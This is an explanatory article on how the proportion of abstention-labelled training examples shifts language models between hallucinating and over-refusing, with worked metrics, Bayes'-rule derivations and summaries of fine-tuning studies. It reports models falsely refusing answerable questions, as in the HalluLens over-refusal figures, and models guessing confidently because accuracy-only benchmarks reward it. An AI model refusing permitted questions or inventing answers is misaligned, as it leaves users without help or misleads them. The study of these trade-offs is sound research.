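# How the share of undefined examples in training affects hallucination on undefined inputs

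## Defined inputs, undefined inputs and how hallucination is counted

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. When a question has no answer that the model can give, the model may decline, for instance with "I don't know", or it may produce a fluent but baseless answer. Researchers call the first response abstention and the second hallucination. Training influences which of the two occurs. Developers can include examples whose target response is an abstention alongside examples with ordinary answers, and they have to choose the proportion of each.

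The undefined share, written u, is the fraction of training examples that have no available answer and are labeled with an abstention. *FinRAG-12B* (2026), which describes a question-answering model for banks, reports that too few of these examples lead to plausible but unsupported responses, and that too many lead to abstention even when the evidence is sufficient. The model's developers therefore tried values of u from 10% to 30% in steps of two percentage points.

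### A lookup table with gaps

Suppose a model has to learn a lookup table, where it receives a key and returns the stored value. The training set holds 1,000 four-letter keys. Of these, 800 have a colour as their value and 200 carry the label "undefined", so u is 0.2. The model learns all 1,000 without a mistake. The test then uses six-digit keys, none of which has a value.

The correct output for every new six-digit key is "undefined", but the training set does not determine this. One rule that fits all 1,000 training examples returns "undefined" unless the key is among the 800 with colours. Another fits them equally well but returns a colour unless the key is among the 200 without, so it gives the wrong output for every new key. A real network need not follow either rule exactly, and the question is how far u moves it toward abstaining on the new keys. A larger u makes "undefined" more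 common as a label, which lowers the evidence needed to output it. This can also cause the network to output "undefined" for a key with a stored colour.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) describes a laboratory counterpart in which a two-layer transformer, a very small version of the architecture behind language models, had to distinguish 15,145 randomly chosen strings (the keys) from the other strings in the same collection. Keys and non-keys have the same form, so the task is difficult because it requires memorization. The six-digit keys add a different difficulty because inputs of that kind never appeared in training.

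### Three sorts of undefined input

An input is defined when a correct answer exists and the model has access to it from its training or the prompt. An input is undefined when the model should abstain, which can happen for three reasons.

Some inputs have no answer because they rest on a false premise, ask about an invented person or book, or leave out a quantity on which the answer depends. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tests abstention on 20 datasets, gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight. It creates some of its undefined inputs by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) uses 270 programming requests that no correct code can satisfy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points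 out that some questions stay unanswerable whatever a model's size or search ability.

In other cases an answer exists but the model has not learned it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The wording of such a question does not show that it is undefined, and the same question is defined for a model that has learned the date. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025), a contest entry, goes further and treats any query as unanswerable if it was hard for the team's current system to answer correctly.

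The answer can also be missing from a text that the user or a search tool supplies. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used two standard datasets of this sort in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. SQuAD 2.0 pairs questions with passages that do not answer them, and MuSiQue has questions that need several documents, one of which its makers removed. In such cases, a model can in principle tell whether the answer is there by reading the supplied text.

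Researchers draw these lines in different places. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), groups ambiguous questions, questions that nobody could answer and questions with insufficient context under the query, and puts the limits of the model's knowledge in a separate category. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, by Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), counts invented entities among the limits of knowledge. It pairs a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* with the same question about *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. There is a case for this choice, since an invented novel and a real but very obscure one may be hard for a model to distinguish if it has learned nothing about either.

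An out-of-distribution input is a test input of a kind that the training mixture did not contain. What makes it new depends on the reason for abstaining. When no answer exists, the question may be flawed in a new way, as when the mixture had invented entities and the test has false premises. When the model lacks the knowledge, the subject is new, as when a model that has learned to abstain on obscure footballers is asked about obscure chemical compounds. When the model is given a text, the documents may be of a new kind (contracts instead of encyclopedia articles), or the answer may be missing in a new way, as when a passage is on topic and lacks only the date the question asks for. Defined inputs can also be out-of-distribution, and a test needs some of them because a model that abstained on everything unfamiliar would otherwise look perfect.

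### Refusing harmful requests

Models also decline requests that could cause harm, such as one for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock. Wen and colleagues count these refusals as abstention, as a matter of human values. Kirichenko and colleagues set aside policy and safety refusals and focus on questions that nobody can answer definitively, and Nguyen and colleagues likewise separate whether a model knows enough from whether it should comply. The narrower sense is the useful one for studying u, because refusing a harmful request gives no information about what the model knows. Training examples of such refusals therefore do not count toward the undefined share.

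The two behaviours are not fully independent, though. Itai and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the internal directions associated with missing knowledge and with harmful requests partly overlap. The number of safety refusals in a mixture could therefore affect abstention even when u is constant.

### The outcomes and the measures

In this example, a test has 1,000 queries, of which 100 are undefined. Model A always answers and is right on 80% of the defined inputs. Model B abstains on 90% of the undefined inputs and on a random 5% of the defined ones. It is right on 80% of the defined inputs it answers. The table uses Wen and colleagues' symbols.

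| Input | Response | Symbol | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined | Correct answer | N1 | 720 | 684 |
| Defined | Wrong answer | N2 | 180 | 171 |
| Defined | Abstention | N3 | 0 | 45 |
| Undefined | Substantive answer (hallucination) | N4 | 100 | 10 |
| Undefined | Abstention | N5 | 0 | 90 |

All the usual measures come from these five counts.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
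|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | N1 / all queries | 72.0% | 68.4% |
| Accuracy with credit for correct abstention | (N1 + N5) / all queries | 72.0% | 77.4% |
| Hallucination rate | N4 / (N4 + N5) | 100% | 10% |
| Over-refusal rate | N3 / (N1 + N2 + N3) | 0% | 5% |
| Refusal rate | (N3 + N5) / all queries | 0% | 13.5% |
| Refusal precision | N5 / (N3 + N5) | none (no abstentions) | 66.7% |

Model A has the higher plain accuracy even though it invents an answer to every undefined input. Plain accuracy gives zero points for both abstentions and wrong answers, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues argue that most current benchmarks work this way, and that a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain. Their later article in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*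 (2026), identifies both accuracy-based evaluation and next-word prediction as sources of unwarranted guessing.

If correct abstentions earn credit, B scores higher than A when more than about 4.3% of queries are undefined inputs. Penalizing wrong answers also puts B ahead, as long as the penalty is more than about 0.36 of a point. The Meta KDD Cup added one point for each correct answer and subtracted one for each incorrect answer. Under that rule A would score 720 − 280 = 440 and B would score 684 − 181 = 503.

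Refusal precision depends heavily on the ratio of defined to undefined inputs in the test. With 500 of each, B would abstain correctly 450 times and mistakenly 25 times, giving a precision of 94.7% instead of 66.7%. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) evaluates models on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, and hamel.dev's *How do we evaluate a model's ability to express uncertainty* (2025), a practitioner's guide, recommends roughly that balance as a starting point. The design is reasonable, but precision on such a test will be higher than in a service where undefined questions are rare. The hallucination rate and the over-refusal rate are better for comparing mixtures because each uses only one class of input, so the ratio doesn't affect them.

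Hallucination rates have to be reported together with false refusals of answerable questions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a stress test of 100 items on which abstention is always right, so a system that abstained on everything would get full marks. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that on a factual task in the HalluLens benchmark, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate among attempted answers but falsely refused 56.77% of the answerable questions.

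### Other quantities with the same name

HalluLens, in that task, divides wrong answers by attempted answers, which would give model B a rate of 181 out of 865, or 20.9%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a widely used leaderboard of factual knowledge, divides incorrect answers by all responses that are not correct, including abstentions. B's rate would then be 181 out of 316, or 57.3%. All of these figures are valid, but hallucination rates from different papers may be different fractions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) keeps this rate separate from accuracy, which matters because the two measures can favor different models. At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

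Abstention recall has a similar problem. Most readers would take it to mean the share of undefined inputs on which the model abstains, which is 90% for B. The formula in Wen and colleagues' survey also counts wrong answers to defined inputs in the denominator, which gives 90 out of 271, or 33.2%.

The hallucination rate depends on how questions are labelled as well as on the formula used. If a tester followed the DB3 team and moved every question that A gets wrong into the undefined class, that class would grow from 100 to 280 questions. Model B would then have a hallucination rate of 64.6%, with no change in its behaviour.

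The hallucination rate also depends on what counts as abstaining. In *Refusing the Impossible*, 54% of responses to the impossible requests were ungrounded code and 31% were refusals. The remaining 15% were grounded answers that did not refuse, such as a correction of a misspelled name. A strict count of substantive answers would class those as hallucinations, which seems harsh. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as abstention if it points out the unanswerable part of the prompt. Their judge, a language model, was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, checked three graders against 240 hand-labelled replies. Two language models matched the hand labels on 97.1% and 95.4% of replies, and a fixed set of matching rules did so on 83.8%. With errors of that size, a difference of a few percentage points between two training mixtures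 may come from the grader.

### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with a target response, and each update raises the probability of that response. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model samples its own responses, a grader gives each a reward, and the updates favour responses with higher rewards. The DB3 team used both methods to pursue the same goal. Their supervised data paired unanswerable queries with "I don't know" and answerable ones with the reference answer. Their reward scheme gave k for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an incorrect answer. The refusal reward is the reward for an abstention on a scale where a correct answer receives 1, so in this scheme it is 0. In supervised fine-tuning,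 the undefined share sets how often the model sees an abstention as the target, whereas in reinforcement fine-tuning it sets how often abstaining receives the highest reward. Rewards can reinforce abstention only if the model sometimes abstains in its sampled responses.

### What a comparison of mixtures must hold fixed

A team with 10,000 defined examples can compare u = 0.2 with u = 0 in two ways. It can replace 2,000 of them with undefined examples, which keeps the total at 10,000 but leaves only 8,000 defined examples, so a fall in accuracy might come from less practice at answering. Or it can keep all 10,000 and add 2,500 undefined ones. One pass over the data then takes 25% more training steps (updates to the network), so a fall in the hallucination rate might come from longer training. If the team stops both runs after the same number of steps, the model trains on only four fifths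 of the larger set. No design can vary u while holding both the total and the number of defined examples constant, so the most convincing comparison uses both methods. Early stopping, which *FinRAG-12B* used, further complicates the comparison because it ends a run when the loss on held-out examples stops improving, and that point can differ between mixtures.

Prompt wording needs as much care as the data. Moon added one line to the prompt that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", and the mean abstention rate of 12 model checkpoints rose from 20% to 91% without retraining. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained with an instruction to say "I don't know" included in half of the prompts. When the researchers removed the instruction from the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. Two mixtures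 are comparable only if the test prompt is the same for both and relates to their training prompts in the same way.

Training sets with the same u can still differ in content. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a Llama model trained on 1,000 refusals and 1,000 ordinary answers refused 82% of test questions of the kind it had trained on and 28% of another kind. The content of the defined examples can also matter, since answers to questions about unfamiliar facts may teach a model to guess. If the undefined examples come from a different dataset than the defined ones, a model may learn the style of the dataset instead of the reason for abstaining. Itai and colleagues addressed a version of this problem in their measurements of internal activity by building pairs of questions from one template that differ only in the phrase that makes abstention right.

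## How the undefined share shifts the decision to abstain

The probability that a model gives to abstaining depends both on the input itself and on how common undefined inputs were in training. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with a base rate, separates these two influences. It is simplest for a classifier that only sorts inputs into defined and undefined. For an input x,

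odds that x is undefined = likelihood ratio × u / (1 − u)

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly x suggests that the input is undefined. If questions like x make up 5% of undefined inputs and 1% of defined inputs, the ratio is 5. The other factor, the odds before the classifier takes x into account, depends only on the undefined share. The table applies the rule with a likelihood ratio of 5.

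| u | u / (1 − u) | Odds that x is undefined | Probability | Shift in log-odds relative to u = 50% | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 83% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 0.56 | 36% | −2.2 | 9 |
| 1% | 1/99 | 0.05 | 5% | −4.6 | 99 |

The evidence is the same in every row, but a classifier that picks the more likely class will call x undefined at u = 50% and defined at 10% or 1%. Evidence of 5 to 1 adds 1.6 to the natural log-odds, which is too little to offset the 2.2 lost when u falls from 50% to 10%. *FinRAG-12B* tested values of u from 10% to 30%. As u rises over that range, the evidence ratio needed for abstention falls from 9 to 2.3.

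*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves a theorem that converts the probability of a class at one base rate into its probability at another. The theorem is about true probabilities. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) points out that a neural network's outputs approximate these if training uses a suitable loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and reaches its minimum.

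### The trade between the two errors

Changing u shifts the log-odds that an input is undefined by the same amount for every input, so it cannot change how the inputs rank. If the classifier gives a question with a false premise lower odds of being undefined than an obscure but answerable question, no value of u will make it abstain on the first and answer the second.

A simple geometric example shows how this affects the error rates. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, tested classifiers on points from two bell-shaped clouds centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with only 5% of the points in the first cloud. Suppose that the first cloud represents undefined inputs and that both clouds have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. A classifier that follows Bayes' rule exactly would then have these error rates:

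| u | Hallucination rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 35% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 26% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 18% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 13% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 7.9% | 7.9% |

Raising the undefined share of training examples (u) from 10% to 30% halves the hallucination rate but triples the over-refusal rate. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of users' queries are undefined. If 50 out of 1,000 queries are undefined, training at u = 5% leads to about 18 hallucinations and 7 needless abstentions, while training at u = 50% leads to about 4 hallucinations and 75 needless abstentions.

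The formula covers only the effect of the base rate. In real training, extra undefined examples also help the network learn which features indicate that an input is undefined. This improves the likelihood ratio, so both error rates may fall when a small training set gains more undefined examples.

### Why a text generator differs from a classifier

A language model has many possible answers instead of a single "defined" label. Under greedy decoding, it outputs the most likely token at each step, so it abstains when abstention is more likely than the top answer, even if all answers combined are more likely.

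At u = 10%, evidence favoring "undefined" by 5 to 1 gives "I don't know" a probability of 36%. If ten answers share the other 64% equally, each has 6.4%, so greedy decoding abstains even though a two-class classifier would choose "defined". If one popular guess has 48%, the model gives that guess instead. At u = 1%, the same evidence gives "I don't know" only 5% and each of the ten answers 9.5%, so the model answers. With n equally likely answers, greedy decoding abstains when the probability of "I don't know" exceeds 1/(n + 1), which is about 9% for ten answers. The same training mixture can therefore lead the model to abstain on a question with many plausible answers and hallucinate on one with an obvious wrong answer.

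Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, used the same arithmetic to explain why a language model's most likely output is often a bad one. In one example, a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and noise in the training data sometimes replaces the translation with one of ten bad outputs. If the noise affects less than a third of the examples, a perfectly trained model's most likely output is still a correct translation. For a scientific abstract with 2^100 good versions, noise in one example out of a trillion is enough to make a bad output the most likely.

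They also searched for the most likely complete response of Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Of 1,000 prompts, 4.6% had a placeholder meaning "no output" as the most likely response, and another 16% had an empty response. The prompts with empty responses were generally more open-ended. Greedy decoding does not always find the most likely complete response, so these figures do not measure how often Alpaca gives such responses in ordinary use.

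The wording of the targets matters because the model generates one token at a time. If all ten answers begin with "It", that first token has a probability of 64%, compared with 36% for "I". A birthday has 365 possible values, but if the reply starts with the month, the first step has only twelve options. Varying the wording of abstentions can split their probability. If the training set uses six equally common refusals that start with different words, each first word has a probability of 6%, slightly below the 6.4% for each of ten answers that also start with different words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on excessive refusals, avoids this problem in measurement by summing the probabilities of a set of refusal phrases.

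Sampling in proportion to the same probabilities gives a different result, because the model then abstains 36% of the time no matter how the other 64% is divided among the answers. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the decoding method. Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by measuring the commit-abstain margin before the model writes anything. This margin is the score of the most likely answering token minus that of the most likely abstaining token.

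### Examples and target tokens

The undefined share is a fraction of examples, but training code often averages the loss over tokens. Suppose 10% of the examples have a 5-token refusal as their target and the rest have a 200-token answer. In every 100 examples, the refusals contribute 50 target tokens and the answers 18,000. The refusals supply only about 0.3% of the target tokens, so most of the training signal concerns the content and wording of answers.

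The model largely decides whether to abstain at the first token of its response, and every example has one first token. If all tokens have equal weight, 10% of the first tokens belong to refusals, so the base rate in Bayes' rule remains 10% even though refusals make up only 0.3% of all tokens. Their small share of tokens is more likely to affect how quickly the network learns to tell defined and undefined inputs apart.

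The result changes if the code averages the loss within each example and then across examples. The first token of a refusal then has a weight of 1/5, and the first token of an answer 1/200. This multiplies the prior odds by 40, from 1/9 to 4.4, as if 82% of the examples were undefined. With evidence of 5 to 1, the probability of abstention would then be 96% instead of 36%. Two teams with identical data could therefore get very different abstention rates, at least in the ideal case where the outputs match the probabilities that minimize the loss.

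### Correcting for the wrong share

The best u for learning may differ from the share of undefined queries the model receives in use. A team might train on equal numbers of defined and undefined inputs so that the model sees enough of both, then release it to users whose queries are undefined only 5% of the time. Without a correction, the model's log-odds of "undefined" would be too high by 2.9, so a predicted probability of 83% should be 21%.

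**Resampling** means duplicating training examples of one class or deleting examples of the other. Suppose the model should abstain whenever the probability of "undefined" exceeds p, but the learning method uses a threshold of 50%. Elkan's formula then multiplies the number of defined examples by p / (1 − p). If a hallucination is four times as bad as a needless abstention, p is 20%, so the team should keep a quarter of the defined examples, with the same mix of questions as before.

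By the same formula, if 5% of queries in use are undefined, training on a balanced set (u = 50%) without a correction implicitly treats one hallucination as being as bad as 19 needless abstentions. That weighting may be appropriate for medical advice, but a team should choose it deliberately.

**Loss weighting** keeps the examples unchanged and multiplies the loss on one class by the same factor. In Elkan's theory, weighting and resampling are interchangeable. But he recommended training on the original data and then adjusting the decision threshold, because rebalancing had little effect on the Bayesian and decision-tree methods he examined.

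Moving the threshold requires no further training. Saerens and colleagues multiply each class's probability by the ratio of that class's new share to its training share, then rescale the results to add up to one. They trained a small network on 500 cases from each of two classes and tested it on sets with other proportions. When the first class made up 10% of a test set, the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%.

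Saerens and colleagues' method can also estimate the new share from unlabeled inputs. It starts with the training share, corrects the output for every new input, averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeats these steps until the estimate stops changing. In the same test, the estimated share was 14.7% and the true share was 10%, but accuracy still reached 93.6%. A question-answering service could in principle estimate the share of its queries that are undefined in this way.

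**Logit adjustment** applies a similar correction to the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Menon and colleagues subtract the logarithm of each class's training share from its logit. At u = 10%, this raises "undefined" by 2.2 relative to "defined", which cancels the shift in the first table. The correction is meant to minimize the average of the classes' error rates, with each class counting equally, so a service with 5% undefined queries would need a different offset.

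The adjustment can also go into the loss during training, which makes the network learn a larger margin for rare classes. On an image dataset where the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the rarest, ordinary training gave an average error of 27.2%. Adjustment after training reduced this to 22.6%, and adjustment in the loss reduced it to 22.3%. Scaling the offset by the best factor brought the error with adjustment after training down to 19.1%. Menon and colleagues explain that scaling matters because neural networks' probabilities are often poorly calibrated, meaning that they do not match the actual frequencies.

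A team that applies two of these methods may correct twice for the same imbalance. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tests this combination on another image set. Accuracy was 47.2% with logit adjustment alone and fell to 45.0% when balanced resampling was added. Accuracy on rare classes rose from 26.1% to 31.4%, but on common classes it fell from 62.4% to 48.7%. The equivalent error in a language model would be to raise u and also lower the threshold for abstention without accounting for the higher u.

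Even a single correction can use the wrong base rate. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) corrects with the average probability that the trained model gives each class, instead of the class's share of the training data. This improved twelve image classifiers by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points. The difference between the two probably matters more for language models, because a model may already tend to abstain or answer before fine-tuning.

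Applying the correction to a language model also requires a step where the model chooses between refusing and answering, since refusals and answers can begin with many different tokens. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) create this step by putting a special token before every response in the training data, one for refusals and another for answers. The user can then set how probable the refusal token must be for the model to refuse. According to Jain and colleagues, the usual alternative is to train several models with different proportions of refusals in their data.

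By default, their Llama model with a single refusal token refused 90.7% of incomplete requests and 13.3% of answerable questions that resembled ones it should refuse. With a threshold of 10%, these rates rose to 95.0% and 22.8%. Changing the threshold without changing u thus produced the trade-off that the derivation predicts.

### Where the derivation stops

Using Bayes' rule to correct for the undefined share assumes that defined and undefined inputs each look the same in training and in use, and that only their proportions differ. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that this is hard to ensure for rare classes because their few training examples cover so little of what may appear later. Undefined inputs are especially varied. If the undefined examples in training are mostly questions about invented people, while those from users mostly leave out necessary details, correcting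 for the share does not correct for the difference in content.

The content of the training examples can also affect abstention when u hardly changes. Jain and colleagues added about 2,000 refusals of time-related questions to Alpaca's training set, which has about 52,000 examples. The model then refused about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from roughly zero. When they also added an answerable time-related question for every refusal, this increase did not occur. The answerable questions lowered u by only about 0.1 of a percentage point, so the change in u cannot explain the improvement. These examples presumably taught the model which time-related questions it could answer.

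Loss weighting also becomes less effective in networks flexible enough to classify every training example correctly. Once the loss on each example is close to zero, multiplying it by ten changes little. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training. After 1,000 passes over the data, the weights had no clear relation to the fraction of test images that the network classified as dogs.

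Xu, Ye and Ruan later explained this fading formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021), and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reproduced it. The fading may take a long time to appear in language models, though. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases, predictions under the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, while developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four. Weights could therefore still matter in a short fine-tuning run, depending on when training stops. Their influence would also depend on L2 regularization, a penalty on large network parameters, which restored part of the weights' effect. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the size of this restored effect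 depends on settings unrelated to the weights.

Deleting examples had a more lasting effect than weighting. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training set, the network assigned more test images to the larger class, along with more images of eight kinds of object it had never trained on and more random noise. Giving the smaller class more weight did not cancel the bias. The result supports the idea that class shares can influence decisions on out-of-distribution inputs, but it comes from an image classifier, and the deletions also shrank the training set.

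The result also suggests that repeating undefined examples may not have the same effect as adding new ones. A team can reach a given share with 2,000 different undefined examples or with 200 repeated ten times. The theory behind Byrd and Lipton's experiment, which applies to simpler networks, implies that the final boundary between the classes depends only on the positions of the examples, so adding new examples can move it but repeating existing ones does not.

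For inputs of a new kind, the training set provides no basis for estimating the likelihood ratio. In the lookup-table example, it contains no six-digit keys, defined or undefined. If the network treated a new key as neutral evidence, the ratio would be 1 and "undefined" would have a probability of 20%, the same as its share of the training set. Greedy decoding would then abstain if eight colours shared the remaining 80% equally, but return a colour if there were only two. But nothing in training makes the ratio equal 1. If a six-digit key happened to resemble defined keys in some feature that the network uses, the ratio could be 1 to 100, and even raising u to 50% would leave the probability of "undefined" at about 1%.

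## What a model falls back on when an input is unfamiliar

When a fine-tuned language model is asked about something it barely knows, its response tends to resemble the targets of the unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues reported this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2025; preprint 2024). The model invents an answer if those training questions had ordinary answers, and abstains if they had "I don't know". The undefined share u therefore cannot predict the hallucination rate by itself, because the rate also depends on how many unfamiliar examples have an answer as their target.

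### Blind guesses

A fine-tuning example is unfamiliar if it is about something the model met rarely or never in pretraining. For a familiar example, such as a question about the capital of France, pretraining has already linked the question to its answer. For an unfamiliar one this link is missing, so the network finds it harder to fit the target. It can still reduce its loss with what Kang and colleagues call a "blind guess", a single distribution of responses that it uses for every unfamiliar input:

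P_unf = the distribution P(y) that minimizes Σ L(P(y), sᵢ) over the unfamiliar examples

Here y is a response, sᵢ is the target or reward for example i, and L is the loss. P(y) does not depend on the question. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is lowest when P(y) matches the frequencies of the targets. If 70 out of 100 unfamiliar examples have "I don't know" as their target, the best blind guess gives that response a probability of 70%. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that models learn this distribution during fine-tuning and default to it when a new question is unfamiliar. Defaulting in this way requires an internal signal of familiarity, which may come from circuits that respond to known entities.

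### Experiments that changed only the labels

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and repeated some of the experiments with Mistral 7B. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by giving it to the pretrained model with a few solved examples. For TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, they sampled 12 answers and classed the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D, they used the probability the model assigned to the correct letter. They balanced the MMLU training set so that half of its examples were unfamiliar.

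One MMLU training set had targets spread evenly over the four answer letters. Another used all four letters for familiar examples but only B and C, in equal numbers, for unfamiliar ones. A model that cannot predict the answers to those unfamiliar examples can lower its average loss on them from 1.39 to 0.69 by splitting its probability evenly between B and C instead of among all four letters. After fine-tuning, both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first set approached 25% for each letter, and those of the other model approached 50% each for B and C.

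The TriviaQA experiment compared three ways of labelling the same questions:

| Training labels | Response to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answers to all questions | Increasingly wrong answers |
| Correct answers to familiar questions, "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones | Increasingly "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random | A mixture of wrong answers and "I don't know" that did not depend on familiarity |

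The random placement is an important control because it kept the number of abstentions the same for the second and third models. Only the second learned when to abstain, so models trained on the same proportion of "I don't know" targets can behave very differently.

Reinforcement fine-tuning gave a similar result. Kang and colleagues rewarded a correct answer with +2 and a wrong answer with −3. Abstaining received −3 in one version and 0 in the other. If the model is right with probability p, answering has an expected reward of 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3. When abstaining receives 0, answering has the higher expected reward only if p exceeds 60%. With four options and no knowledge, p is 0.25 and the expected reward for guessing is −1.75, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. On unfamiliar questions, the models trained with the first reward increasingly guessed, and those trained with the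 second increasingly abstained.

Before this stage, the researchers had trained the models with supervised fine-tuning to abstain on half of the MMLU questions and 40% of the TriviaQA questions, so the models abstained often enough for the reward to affect this behavior.

The same effect can distort the reward. Developers often use a second network, a reward model, to grade responses when checking each one is too slow or expensive. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones. If all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the reward model rated unfamiliar responses as correct whether or not they were true, and if all were incorrect, it rated them as incorrect. The first error is more harmful because it rewards the language model for inventing facts.

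One experiment compared a "conservative" reward model, trained on the pretrained model's own responses, with a reward model trained on responses from GPT-3.5. The pretrained model's responses on unfamiliar subjects are mostly wrong. After reinforcement fine-tuning on biographies and on plots of books and films, the model trained with the conservative reward model produced far fewer false facts and about as many true ones, mainly by giving less detail. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, a model with only supervised fine-tuning described a furry yellow dog and his owner, while the model trained with the conservative reward model said only that it was a series of short films with puppets.

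All of these tests used questions from the same datasets as the fine-tuning examples, so only their subjects were unfamiliar. The experiments do not show what happens when the form of the question is also new. Kang and colleagues also note that their hypothesis describes entirely unfamiliar inputs, while many real questions are partly familiar.

### Two shares to keep apart

Unfamiliar examples labelled with abstention contribute to the undefined share u. Unfamiliar examples labelled with answers belong to a different share, which can be written w. Both are fractions of the whole training set. If all the undefined examples are unfamiliar, the blind guess gives abstention a probability of

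u / (u + w)

The table shows how this works for a training set of 10,000 examples.

| Abstentions | Unfamiliar examples with answers | u | w | Probability of abstention in the blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% |

The first three mixtures have the same u but very different fallbacks, and the second and fourth have the same fallback even though u is four times as high in the fourth. Two teams could therefore report opposite results for u = 10% if only one had removed unfamiliar facts from its ordinary training data.

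This agrees with Bayes' rule if we treat unfamiliarity as evidence that an example is undefined. In the third mixture, all of the undefined examples are unfamiliar, but so are 4,000 of the 9,000 others, so the likelihood ratio is only 2.25. Multiplying it by prior odds of 1/9 gives odds of 0.25, or a 20% probability that an unfamiliar example is undefined. Each unfamiliar example with an answer makes unfamiliarity weaker evidence that the model should abstain.

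A team that starts from the third mixture can raise the fallback probability to 50% by adding 3,000 abstentions, which raises u to 31%, or by deleting 3,000 of the unfamiliar examples with answers, which raises u only to 14%. Relabeling unknown questions as "I don't know" would require changing only 1,500 examples, because each change lowers w and raises u.

The formula is an idealization. A real model can use the type of question even if it has learned nothing about the subject, so it may have one guess for countries and another for birthdays. Greedy decoding can also select a single common answer over abstention. Some undefined inputs contain nothing unfamiliar. In the question about the dog's prednisone, the model has to detect that the weight is missing, and a signal of unfamiliarity would not help with that.

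### The effect of training on unknown facts

Several experiments have varied w, or something close to it, with no abstentions in the training data. Most of them test questions whose answers the model knew before fine-tuning, and count a wrong answer as a "hallucination". Those questions are defined inputs, so the errors measure another harm of training on unfamiliar examples with answers, not the hallucination rate on undefined inputs.

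Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a version of PaLM 2, a Google model now several generations old, on questions it had to answer from memory (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*). They kept the training set the same size and varied the fraction of unknown facts and the length of training. The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones, and as it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly linearly. Accuracy also fell on kinds of facts that the training set did not contain. Stopping early avoided most of the loss, because the model had not yet learned many of the unknown facts. Removing the unknown facts from the training set also protected accuracy in long runs.

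Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic comparison with newer models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They classed a fact as known if the model answered correctly under all 20 prompts, and as unknown if it answered correctly under none. One training set had 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and another had only the known ones. They then tested the models on known facts that were in neither set.

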